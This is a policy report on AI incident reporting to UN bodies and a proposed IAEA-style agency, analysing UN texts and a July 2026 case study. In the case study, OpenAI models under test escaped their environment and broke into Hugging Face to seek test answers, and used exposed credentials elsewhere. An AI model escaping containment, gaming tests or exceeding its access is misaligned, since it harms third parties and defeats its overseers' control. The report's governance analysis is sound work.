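# AI incident reporting to the United Nations and to a proposed IAEA-style agency

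## What is an AI incident report, and why send one to an international body?

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused or nearly caused harm. Someone with knowledge of the event sends it to an organisation partly responsible for preventing similar events. Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals have filed such reports for decades. AI developers are newer to the practice, and their legal duties are to report to domestic or regional authorities. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), which draws on nine safety-critical industries in the United States, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025.

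No treaty gives an international body the job of receiving reports about advanced AI. In principle, the United Nations or a new agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could take it on. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and runs its own incident reporting systems.

### Incidents, near misses and reports

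In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have led to an incident but did not. The OECD has kept this wording in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and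 Hazards Monitor*, which explains how its public tracker works.

Because "development" counts, a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can cause an incident during an internal test, before any customer has used it. Interactions between several AI agents also count, as do financial losses to a company, which are treated as harm to property. A "serious" incident must involve a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm to rights, property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to judge what is serious.

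Definitions of an AI incident vary. Wei and Heim count near misses as well as harm, and observe that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records that 36 experts at a closed meeting in London that December still disagreed about near misses, deliberate misuse of systems that work as intended, and diffuse effects such as job losses. A definition broad enough to include early warnings also brings in so many minor reports that the important ones are hard to find. The OECD's separation of harm from close calls has a practical advantage for an international body, since a state may well accept a duty to report harm long before it accepts a duty to report close calls.

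Reports also come in two forms. A notification is a prompt notice that something has happened, sent before the cause is known. A full report follows with details and findings. Wei and Heim suggest this phased approach for high-severity AI incidents, and the EU's AI Act allows for it. The nearest thing to an international template for a full report is *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which reduced 88 candidate criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include the date and description of the event, the severity of the harm, the people affected, the model and its training data, and the system's task.

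### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing models for their hacking ability when they got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the models were looking for the answers to the test. The public learned the facts piece by piece over more than two months.

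Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident, on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It did not yet know which model was responsible. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company had gone to law enforcement and recommended that users replace their access tokens. OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

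In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility for the breach, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports a spokesperson as saying that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but does not name them. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face released a technical post-mortem at about the same time.

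The fullest accounts, a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, came out on 26 August. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report put the start of the incident weeks earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that the company conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

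On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models during training and testing. Governments, universities and public agencies ran some of the websites involved. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI generally withholds names when the affected parties need protection, and that American newspapers had identified two US government departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

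Under the OECD's definitions, the May episode was a hazard and the July breach was an incident, though whether it was a serious incident is debatable. The OECD's tracker draws its cases from news coverage, so it could have caught only the breach at the time, when only people inside OpenAI knew about the May episode. No treaty required OpenAI, or the United States as the host state (the state with legal authority over the developer), to tell another government anything at any stage.

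The international side of the case is easy to overstate. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, and the government bodies that the press has named are American. But most of the names have been withheld, so a government elsewhere cannot tell from the public record whether it was an affected state, meaning one where the models did harm or could have.

### Seven design choices

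Whoever sets up a reporting system must decide who reports what to whom, and what happens next. Wei and Heim divide these decisions into seven dimensions, which the right-hand column applies to the breach.

| Dimension | Options | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | OpenAI presented its first statement as help for defenders |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | The victim went public first, the developer five days later |
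| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | OpenAI first saw a security problem, later a problem of model behaviour |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard (a dangerous condition in the system), situation (that condition meets the outside world), near miss, harm event | Warning signs in May, harm in July |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | No international duty; domestic duties may have applied |
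| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Both companies reported under their own names |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Public reports, and an outside review of a period that OpenAI chose |

These choices constrain one another. Voluntary reporting requires some protection for those who report, so a system that punishes them usually has to make reporting mandatory. The level of risk a system covers has the most effect on how many reports it receives. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system that accepts near misses should expect far more reports than one restricted to incidents that caused harm. They find that in other industries, national and international systems concentrate on incidents that are severe, that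 predict greater risks or that a whole industry can learn from, while local systems handle the rest.

Their evidence has limits here because the case studies are American and exclude security incidents in which an outsider compromises an AI system. The breach only partly fits that exclusion, since it was a security incident for Hugging Face but the intruder was another company's AI.

### Warning, learning and accountability

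An international body could use incident reports to warn other states, to learn across cases, or to hold someone to account. Wei and Heim treat only learning and accountability as policy goals. Warning should be a separate goal at the international level, because the people at risk may live under a government that has no authority over the developer and no line of communication to it.

A warning is useful only while the recipient can still act on it, which for a network intrusion means hours or days. It can be very short, listing only which services are at risk, what to look for, what to do and whom to call. The cause and the culprit's name can follow later. On 16 July, Hugging Face could tell its users to replace their tokens even though it did not know whose models had attacked it. It had also stopped the intrusion without help from any international body, which is a fair argument against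 building one for cases like this. But OpenAI was still notifying other affected parties on a rolling basis in late September, ten weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. An international contact point could have passed a provisional notice to governments in July so that they could check their own systems, though it would not have shortened the search through past model activity.

Learning from incidents takes months and depends on many comparable cases, including those that ended well. Analysts need to know the cause, the test conditions, the kind of model and which controls failed, but often don't need to know who the developer was. Perset and colleagues argue that a common format lets policymakers learn from harms in other countries and prevent repeats, and that aligning national systems later would be costly. Classifying a case too quickly can also lead to mistakes. OpenAI at first viewed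 the breach primarily as a security issue, but later concluded that it was driven by models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies contrary to what their developers intended. An international database that relied on the July statement would have misclassified the case.

A body needs names, dates and evidence that an outsider has checked to hold a developer or a state to account. In this case it would want to know who at OpenAI learned of the May episode, what they did about it and who allowed the tests to continue. Such an inquiry can take months or years and requires the authority to demand documents. METR and Redwood lacked the authority to set the scope of their work, and the period they examined began six weeks after OpenAI's team had noticed the problem.

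Putting all this through a single channel is likely to fail. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim for both learning and accountability, because a company that fears a fine has reason to keep quiet. American aviation separates the two goals by sending voluntary safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The aviation regulator cannot, with certain exceptions, use those reports for enforcement. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system modeled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and AI developers may also stay out, since they compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical data. There is also some evidence for mandatory reporting. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. An international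 body with more than one purpose would probably need separate channels, each with its own deadlines and rules on who may read what.

### What a resolution, a panel and a treaty agency can do

Whether anyone would have to send such a body a report depends on its legal basis. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, can pass a resolution to create a body, fund it and give it tasks. But its resolutions on states' conduct are only recommendations, so it cannot oblige a government to hand over information. The Security Council can bind all member states, though any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

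A UN expert panel has only the tasks and powers that its founding resolution gives it. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to produce annual reports and shorter briefs on AI outside the military domain. One of those briefs dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). A panel of this kind can study what others publish and ask for more information, but a developer or government can refuse.

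A treaty-based agency such as the IAEA has a stronger legal basis, because states that ratify a treaty accept its duties as law. Those duties can include prompt notification, regular declarations and access for inspectors. They bind only the states that join. If an AI agency of this kind had existed in July 2026 without the United States as a member, it would have had no right to a report on the Hugging Face breach. Treaty duties also ordinarily bind governments rather than companies, so each host state would have to pass a law requiring developers to report to a national authority, which would then inform the agency.

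## What did the UN Advisory Body recommend in 2024?

The UN has already considered whether AI needs an international agency. In October 2023, the Secretary-General formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), with 38 members and a secretary drawn from governments, companies, civil society and universities. They served in a personal capacity, and their terms of reference allowed them to give "detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, made seven recommendations. It did not recommend an agency, and the recommendations mention incidents only in one clause of the second.

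The report is non-binding advice. It records a majority consensus, so individual members may disagree with particular passages. The exact wording matters because words such as "could" and "over time" mark ideas that the members raised but did not recommend.

### From the interim report to the final report

The Advisory Body had given incident reporting a more prominent place nine months earlier in its interim report, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, which it launched on 21 December 2023. In its press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) described the central piece of the report as seven functions for a potential institution. The sixth function in the report was "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response", and the seventh was compliance and accountability based on norms.

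Figure 5 of the final report arranges seven functions by institutional "hardness", roughly how much authority over states each would require. Several closely match the interim list, including horizon-scanning, common standards, and collaboration on data, computing power and talent. The sixth is now "Reporting and peer review", and the words "incidents" and "emergency response" do not appear in the figure. Peer review usually means that states examine one another's policies, so a reader who saw only the figure might not guess that the function had covered accidents in the interim list.

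The new label is weak evidence that the UN AI Advisory Body changed its mind, because the Body presents figure 5 as a summary of its interim report's proposals, and the short labels may date from that time. The Body's account of the feedback it received in 2024 is better evidence. Paragraph 49 reports that the feedback "largely confirmed" the need for the functions at the global level. Paragraph 50 makes an exception for the harder ones, including monitoring, verification, reporting, response and enforcement. According to the feedback, states would first have to accept treaty obligations, and no one had yet made the case for giving such functions to an institution.

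At least one consultation discussed incident reporting directly. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a workshop on the interim report, and the society's *UN role in international AI governance* includes incident reporting within one of the four functions that participants examined. The Advisory Body's own expert sessions, which it called "deep dives", covered subjects from agriculture and education to peace and security, but none of the listed titles mentions incidents.

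The final report splits up the interim report's sixth function. It assigns risk monitoring mainly to a proposed scientific panel, which would publish an annual survey of capabilities and risks, and voluntary incident sharing to a proposed policy dialogue. The members left emergency response and the job of receiving and investigating incident reports to an agency that they did not recommend.

### The clause on sharing incidents

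Recommendation 2 proposes a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments and other interested groups, on the margins of existing UN meetings. One of its four purposes, set out in clause (c), would be for participants to voluntarily tell one another about significant AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". Three later passages also deal with incident reporting, each with a different status.

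| Passage | What it contains on incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 2(c) | Voluntary sharing of significant incidents that strained state agencies | Recommended |
| Paragraph 108(f) | Workshops on thresholds for tracking and reporting incidents | A suggestion for running the dialogue |
| Paragraph 208 | Sharing of incident information "over time", compared with IAEA and World Health Organization (WHO) practice | A possible later use of the dialogue |
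| Paragraph 209 | An agency that receives and investigates reports of incidents or misuses | A possible function of an agency not recommended |

The threshold is stricter in the recommendation than in other parts of the report. In paragraph 208, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote of incidents "such as those that stretch or exceed the capacities of existing agencies", and the executive summary has similar language. "Such as" makes the threshold an example, so other incidents could qualify, and "existing agencies" could include international ones. A government that wanted to bring a near miss to the dialogue could cite these passages, but clause (c) is the text the members put forward for adoption.

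Paragraph 108(f) lists the question of what states should report as one of several example topics for workshops, alongside open-source models, human rights law and competition law. The members envisaged companies and civil society as participants. The workshops might have settled the question, but the members did not suggest a reporting threshold themselves or set a date for agreeing on one.

Clause (c) also does not specify who would share an incident, what the account should contain, or who would keep it, all of which a reporting system needs. The proposed AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the dialogue and the panel, consult outside groups and advise the Secretary-General, but its mandate does not include taking in reports between meetings. Paragraph 108(g) does mention a possible repository at the office, but for laws, policies and institutions. With two meetings a year, an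 incident that happened just after one could wait about six months for the next. That is too late for a warning, though governments could still learn from a frank account.

The comparison with the IAEA and WHO in paragraph 208 therefore overstates the similarity. The members described IAEA practice as a source of "mutual reassurance" on nuclear safety and security, and WHO practice as disease surveillance. Both organisations have permanent staff who handle reports, and WHO's member states are legally required to notify it of certain health emergencies. A twice-yearly meeting is also meant for exchanging information, but it has no permanent staff to handle reports, and states have no legal duty to submit them.

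GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, an early and sympathetic account, summarised all seven recommendations and described the dialogue as a place to discuss best practices and the compatibility of national rules. It did not mention incidents, even though GZERO's founder, Ian Bremmer, was one of the Advisory Body's two rapporteurs.

### Testing the threshold on two invented cases

Suppose a small country's grid operator uses AI agents to balance supply and demand. After a software update, the agents misread a sensor fault and disconnect a third of the country's substations. Hospitals switch to generators and water pumps stop. The twelve-member national cyber response team cannot find the cause. On the second day the government asks a neighbour for engineers, and power returns on the fourth.

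This case passes because an AI system caused significant harm and the state's own agency could not cope without help. Other governments would have good reason to listen, especially those whose grid operators use similar software. Clause (c) works well here because the agency's lack of capacity is part of the lesson.

Suppose a developer in a large country is testing an unreleased frontier model on simulated infrastructure. The model finds a flaw in the test software, reaches the internet and comes across working credentials for the control system of a water utility abroad. After 40 minutes, an engineer notices unusual traffic and stops the test before the model has used the credentials. The water supply is unaffected, the developer repairs the flaw, and no government hears about the incident.

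This case does not qualify, because no state agency responded and so none ran short of capacity. It also may not count as one of the "incidents" in clause (c), which does not define the word. The OECD's usage excludes near misses. Yet the warning could be more useful than an account of the power cut, because other developers may be running the same test software and the utility still has exposed credentials. Both problems are easy to fix once someone knows about them.

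Whether an incident meets the threshold depends on the strength of the responder as well as the amount of harm, so the same event can meet it in one country but not in another. If the grid failure had happened in a country with hundreds of trained responders, they might have restored power in an afternoon, and it would not have met the threshold even though the agents had the same fault. Frontier developers are concentrated in countries with large cyber and law enforcement agencies, so their most dangerous failures are among the least likely to meet the threshold at home.

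Companies also handle much of the response to incidents. The UN AI Advisory Body recognised in paragraph 43 that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how others use their systems than most countries acting alone. In July 2026, Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's models. No public evidence suggests that the breach overwhelmed a government agency, so on a strict reading it would also fail the test.

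Even cases that pass would raise two further problems. A government often cannot know whether an incident has exceeded its capacity until the response is well under way, so the threshold is a poor trigger for early notification. To report one, it would also have to tell other states, possibly including rivals, that its agencies had failed to cope. Because clause (c) creates no duty to report and does not promise confidentiality, many governments would probably not report.

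A narrow threshold is still defensible because it would keep routine faults out of a meeting with limited time and direct attention to incidents where a state might need outside help. These are reasons to set a high bar for discussion among ministers or ambassadors, but they don't explain why the bar should depend on the state's capacity to respond rather than on how severe the danger was or how many countries it could reach.

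### Why the members did not recommend an agency

In paragraph 181, the Advisory Body gave its main reasons for not recommending an agency. Its consultations had shown that no one had yet made the case for giving an agency powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members said they had concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. In paragraph 194, they repeated that they did not "currently" recommend an agency, although their terms of reference had included one.

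In these consultations, the UN AI Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and held more than 40 engagements with governments and other groups. Some of those who wrote in asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth", but others had doubts. The members attributed the doubts in paragraph 50 only to "the feedback", so it is hard to judge whether those doubts came mainly from governments that would have to pay, companies that would have to report, or others.

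The lack of political appetite in 2024 bears on whether states would have joined an agency, but it is little evidence of whether one would have been useful. The need for a prior treaty is a stronger objection, but only to compulsory powers, because an agency can receive voluntary reports without a treaty. Recommendation 2(c) would similarly have governments share incidents by choice. The members cited two financial bodies that operate without treaties: the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the international financial system, and the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews states' efforts against money laundering. They did not propose a permanent, voluntary incident office on that model.

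In paragraph 201, the members compared AI with nuclear energy. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the infrastructure, while AI has a vast range of uses and its most powerful capabilities are spread across companies and states. The members expected weaponised AI, unlike nuclear weapons, to be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide.

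This argument is strongest against safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks on nuclear material, because inspectors can count and seal material, while a copy of an AI model is much easier to conceal. It is weaker against incident reporting, because a company can describe how its model left a test environment even if no one can count models. The members seem to have accepted part of this, since seven paragraphs later they cited the IAEA as an example for sharing information about incidents. The ease of hiding a model does matter when a body tries to check whether a report is complete, or to find an incident that no one reported.

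The expert opinion the members had gathered also gave them little reason to put accidents with autonomous systems first. In May 2024 the office of the UN's technology envoy polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries about harms over the next 18 months. 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information. Fewer than half said the same of unintended autonomous actions by AI systems or unintended interactions between them, which ranked lowest of the 14 areas surveyed. The Hugging Face breach, which involved both, shows how quickly a risk ranked near the bottom can become a practical problem, though it happened eight months after the 18-month period ended and so does not show that the experts were wrong about that period.

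### What could change the answer

The members left the question of an agency open. In paragraph 195 the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that member states might need a stronger institution, with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement, if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated". Paragraph 207 gives three possible thresholds for beginning that process:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
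- the deployment of systems that no one can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the AI systems of the time.

According to paragraph 209, such an agency could go beyond the dialogue by setting safety standards, monitoring dangerous systems, verifying compliance with international obligations and coordinating emergency responses. It would handle incidents of misuse as well as accidents, and it could investigate the reports it received. The members did not limit those reports to cases in which a state agency had run out of capacity.

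The Advisory Body did not say how to measure the thresholds in paragraph 207, so governments could disagree about how they apply to incidents such as the July 2026 breach. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, which is some evidence of a containment problem, but Hugging Face stopped them, and a single escape does not establish that a system is uncontainable. Hugging Face could not trace the models at first, but OpenAI came forward within days. A government that favours an agency could say that the breach came close to two of the thresholds, while one that opposes an agency could say that it crossed neither.

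The Advisory Body warned in paragraph 206 that, given the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems, waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late. It proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would monitor developments and the scientific panel could commission research on whether an agency had become necessary. Member states would decide whether to begin a formal process. But much of the evidence about whether developers can contain their systems comes from internal tests and near misses, and the recommendations would not have required developers to share it with the panel.

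## Did the 2025 UN resolution give anyone the job of collecting reports?

The 2025 resolution does not require anyone to report AI failures or give any office the job of receiving reports. In September 2024, governments committed to two of the Advisory Body's ideas, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted with the wider Pact for the Future. On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 without a vote, setting out how the panel and dialogue would work. The resolution's text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), does not use the word "incident" in any of its 12 numbered paragraphs.

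### The resolution, paragraph by paragraph

In the preamble, the Assembly limited the resolution and the work of both new bodies to "the non-military domain". This excludes some incidents because of who was using the system, regardless of what went wrong. If a general-purpose model deleted a hospital's files when it had permission only to read them, the government concerned could raise the case at the UN's new Dialogue. If the same model deleted an air force's maintenance records in the same way, the case would probably fall outside the mandate, even though hospitals may be running that model too. The Assembly did not define military purposes or name anyone to settle doubtful cases, such as a company's test under a defence contract. The Hugging Face breach would count as non-military, since a private company was testing its own models and the victim was another company.

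Paragraphs 1 to 3 of the resolution establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel's task is to assess "existing research". That allows it to write the brief on the Hugging Face breach that it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), but not to collect incident reports.

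Paragraph 4 establishes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. One of its purposes is to "share best practices and lessons learned", which is the closest the resolution comes to incident reporting. The seven listed topics include safe and trustworthy AI systems, and transparency, accountability and human oversight, so a government or developer that described an incident would be on topic.

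A lesson learned is much less than a report, however. It contains only what someone chose to make public after investigating an event. The speaker can leave out the date, the model and the control that failed, and nobody at the Dialogue has a right to see the underlying file. The Assembly also asked for "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". Such discussions suit finished lessons, but a government with an unrepaired weakness in its hospital network has good reason not to describe it to companies and rival states. The Advisory Body had at least proposed that participants voluntarily share significant incidents, but the resolution has no equivalent clause.

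Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. The first meeting closed on 7 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach nine days later. The next opens in May 2027, more than nine months after that disclosure. Speaking time at the meeting is also short, and in one Geneva session the moderator limited each panellist to three minutes.

Under paragraph 7, two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and draft a summary of each Dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide to the process, describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum whose outputs are these summaries and inputs to other UN processes. A summary can record that a delegation described an incident, but it isn't binding, and without a common format it would be a poor basis for comparing incidents.

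The word "reporting" occurs once, in paragraph 9, where the Assembly encourages UN agencies to report on "progress and challenges" in helping countries build their AI capacity. This reporting does not cover incidents. Teaching officials to run a national incident office would count as capacity-building, so an agency with a suitable mandate could offer that help now, but the incident reports would stay with the national office.

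The last obstacle is money, because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General in paragraph 10 to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's own office share the secretariat work for the Dialogue. They could probably file a handful of written accounts without new staff, but a contact point that is staffed at night, checks what it receives and protects confidential material would need a budget. In paragraph 11, the Assembly invited voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector, provided the contributions are public. Developers could therefore help to fund a body that might one day receive reports about them, which would be awkward even with full disclosure.

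### What negotiators changed in the drafts

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations as co-facilitators. Three earlier versions of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (revisions 2, 3 and 4) do not mention incidents, near misses or notification, so negotiators did not remove any incident-sharing language between revision 2 and the final text.

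The absence of a clause on incidents from all the drafts could reflect opposition, a lack of interest or a wish to keep the mandate short. A deletion between drafts would have been better evidence of governments' views, because it would presumably have meant that some government objected to the clause. Governments already had access to the idea, since the Advisory Body had published its proposal 11 months before the Assembly adopted the resolution.

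Two other changes do matter for incident reporting.

| Text | Limit to non-military AI | What was to follow the first two Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 2 | Appears only in a description of the Global Digital Compact | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3 | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance, before the review |
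| Revision 4 | Covers the resolution and the activities of both bodies | A declaration negotiated by governments, which others could endorse |
| Final text | As in revision 4 | "Common understandings" from consultations, as an input to the review |

The military limit became stricter with each revision, until it covered the work of the Panel and the Dialogue as well as the resolution itself. The planned outcome became weaker after revision 3, which called for a resolution on AI governance, with facilitators to negotiate it and a deadline. That resolution would have been a natural place to create an incident function. The declaration planned in revision 4 would have had less authority, but companies, which hold most of the information about frontier incidents, could have endorsed it. The final text provides for consultations among governments and does not specify what kind of document, if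 any, they should produce.

### What delegates said about incidents in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The United Nations had grouped the resolution's seven topics into four thematic sessions, none of them devoted to incidents: opportunities and implications, bridging AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

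Secretary-General António Guterres put safety first among his four priorities in a speech recorded in *Setting the Scene*, an automatic, unofficial UN transcript. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, but did not mention incident reporting. The closest he came was proposing an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would detect, report and remove sexual images of children generated by their systems. He did not say who would receive those reports. He also acknowledged that limiting the Dialogue to civilian AI was a weakness, telling delegates that "AI does not respect that line" between civilian and military use.

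Costa Rica, which had helped to negotiate the resolution, made the clearest proposal on incidents the next morning. Its representative, who was co-chairing the session on safe AI, argued that countries did not need identical laws but needed "minimum practical compatibility" in several areas, including incident reporting. She proposed that they make progress before the 2027 Dialogue on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, "interoperable incident reporting" and evaluation in many languages. Each country could phase in the work according to its capacity. The record of this session, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, is also an automatic transcript.

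Interoperable reporting lets a regulator in one country read and compare reports collected in another, without requiring a central collector. If Japan and Brazil used the same categories, each could learn from the other's cases, but each would still decide whether to share its reports. The proposal would not commit any state to creating an international body, but it would make a future one cheaper to run because reports would arrive in a usable form. States would probably find the proposal easier to accept than one for a new UN office.

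Compatibility is also hard to achieve. Later in the same session, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described a failed attempt to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks. He told delegates that in one international standard, transparency meant that a model's decisions should be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping evidence such as system logs. He concluded that anyone comparing rules has to read two or three levels below the headings. Incident reporting has the same problem. If two countries both require reports of "serious incidents" but only one counts near misses, their totals would not be comparable.

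Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave no sign in his speech to the session that he wanted the UN to collect reports. He described the Dialogue as a way to connect national approaches and "not a top-down platform". Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings together companies and civil society, asked for stronger disclosure by private developers and for independent evaluation to make sense of what they disclose. But her proposal concerned information about AI systems in general, and she did not suggest a channel for reporting incidents.

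An organiser explained at another United Nations session that the thematic discussions were meant to produce "possible priority actions" for the Co-Chairs to consider in their summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which presents the Co-Chairs' findings, does not include incident reporting among its four areas of emerging convergence. These are the promise of AI for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights with particular attention to children, and international cooperation. The fourth area includes "inclusive and interoperable approaches", which is broad enough to cover Costa Rica's idea but does not commit anyone to it.

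Governments' own priorities may explain part of this. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking is reasonable for a country with few AI engineers and little computing power, and it is governments that vote in the Assembly. But the Geneva record reflects opinion before the breach became public, so it is weaker evidence of what the same governments would want now.

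### Which coming meetings could add an incident function?

The next occasion is an informal plenary of the General Assembly on responsible AI, scheduled for 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, it is meant to build political support ahead of the 2027 Dialogue. The Assembly does not adopt resolutions at informal meetings, so this one cannot create an incident-reporting function. It may resemble the informal plenary of 19 June 2026, where delegations heard from the Panel's Co-Chairs and responded with statements, including one that the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published as *EU Statement* (2026).

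A meeting without a vote can still show whether a proposal has support, and delegates have more to discuss than they had in Geneva. In September, 22 leaders signed a call asking governments, among other things, to share reports of serious incidents. The United States and China did not sign it. The same month, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a later review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Australia was affected but had no authority over the developer, which is the situation an international reporting channel would be meant for.

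The second Dialogue follows in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Co-Chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* dates their appointment to 16 October 2026. Paragraph 7 lets them choose the main topics, so they can put incident reporting on the agenda themselves. South Korea is one of the few jurisdictions with its own reporting mandate for general-purpose AI, so its ambassador can draw on practical experience, although nothing yet indicates that he will choose the subject.

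Paragraph 8 also directs these two Co-Chairs to hold consultations among governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". Governments could use the consultations to name incident reporting as a priority, adopt shared definitions or recommend that the Assembly create a contact point. They could not create the contact point this way, since the common understandings are only an input to later decisions. Agreement there usually means that no government objects strongly enough to block it. That is difficult to achieve, given that the White House science adviser told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

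Two days in May will not be enough to agree on an incident clause, so a government that wants one in the common understandings would need to circulate wording well before then. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), published before the Geneva meeting, recommended treating the first two Dialogues as one process and using the months between them to develop areas of agreement.

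The high-level review of the Global Digital Compact is the most natural point for a decision on incident reporting. Tanner and colleagues describe the review as coinciding with the May Dialogue, but the resolution places it in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. Participants in a forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution provides for annual meetings with no end date but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, so it is unclear whether they are right. Either way, governments will be considering the terms of reference at the review and could add an incident function by adopting a new resolution.

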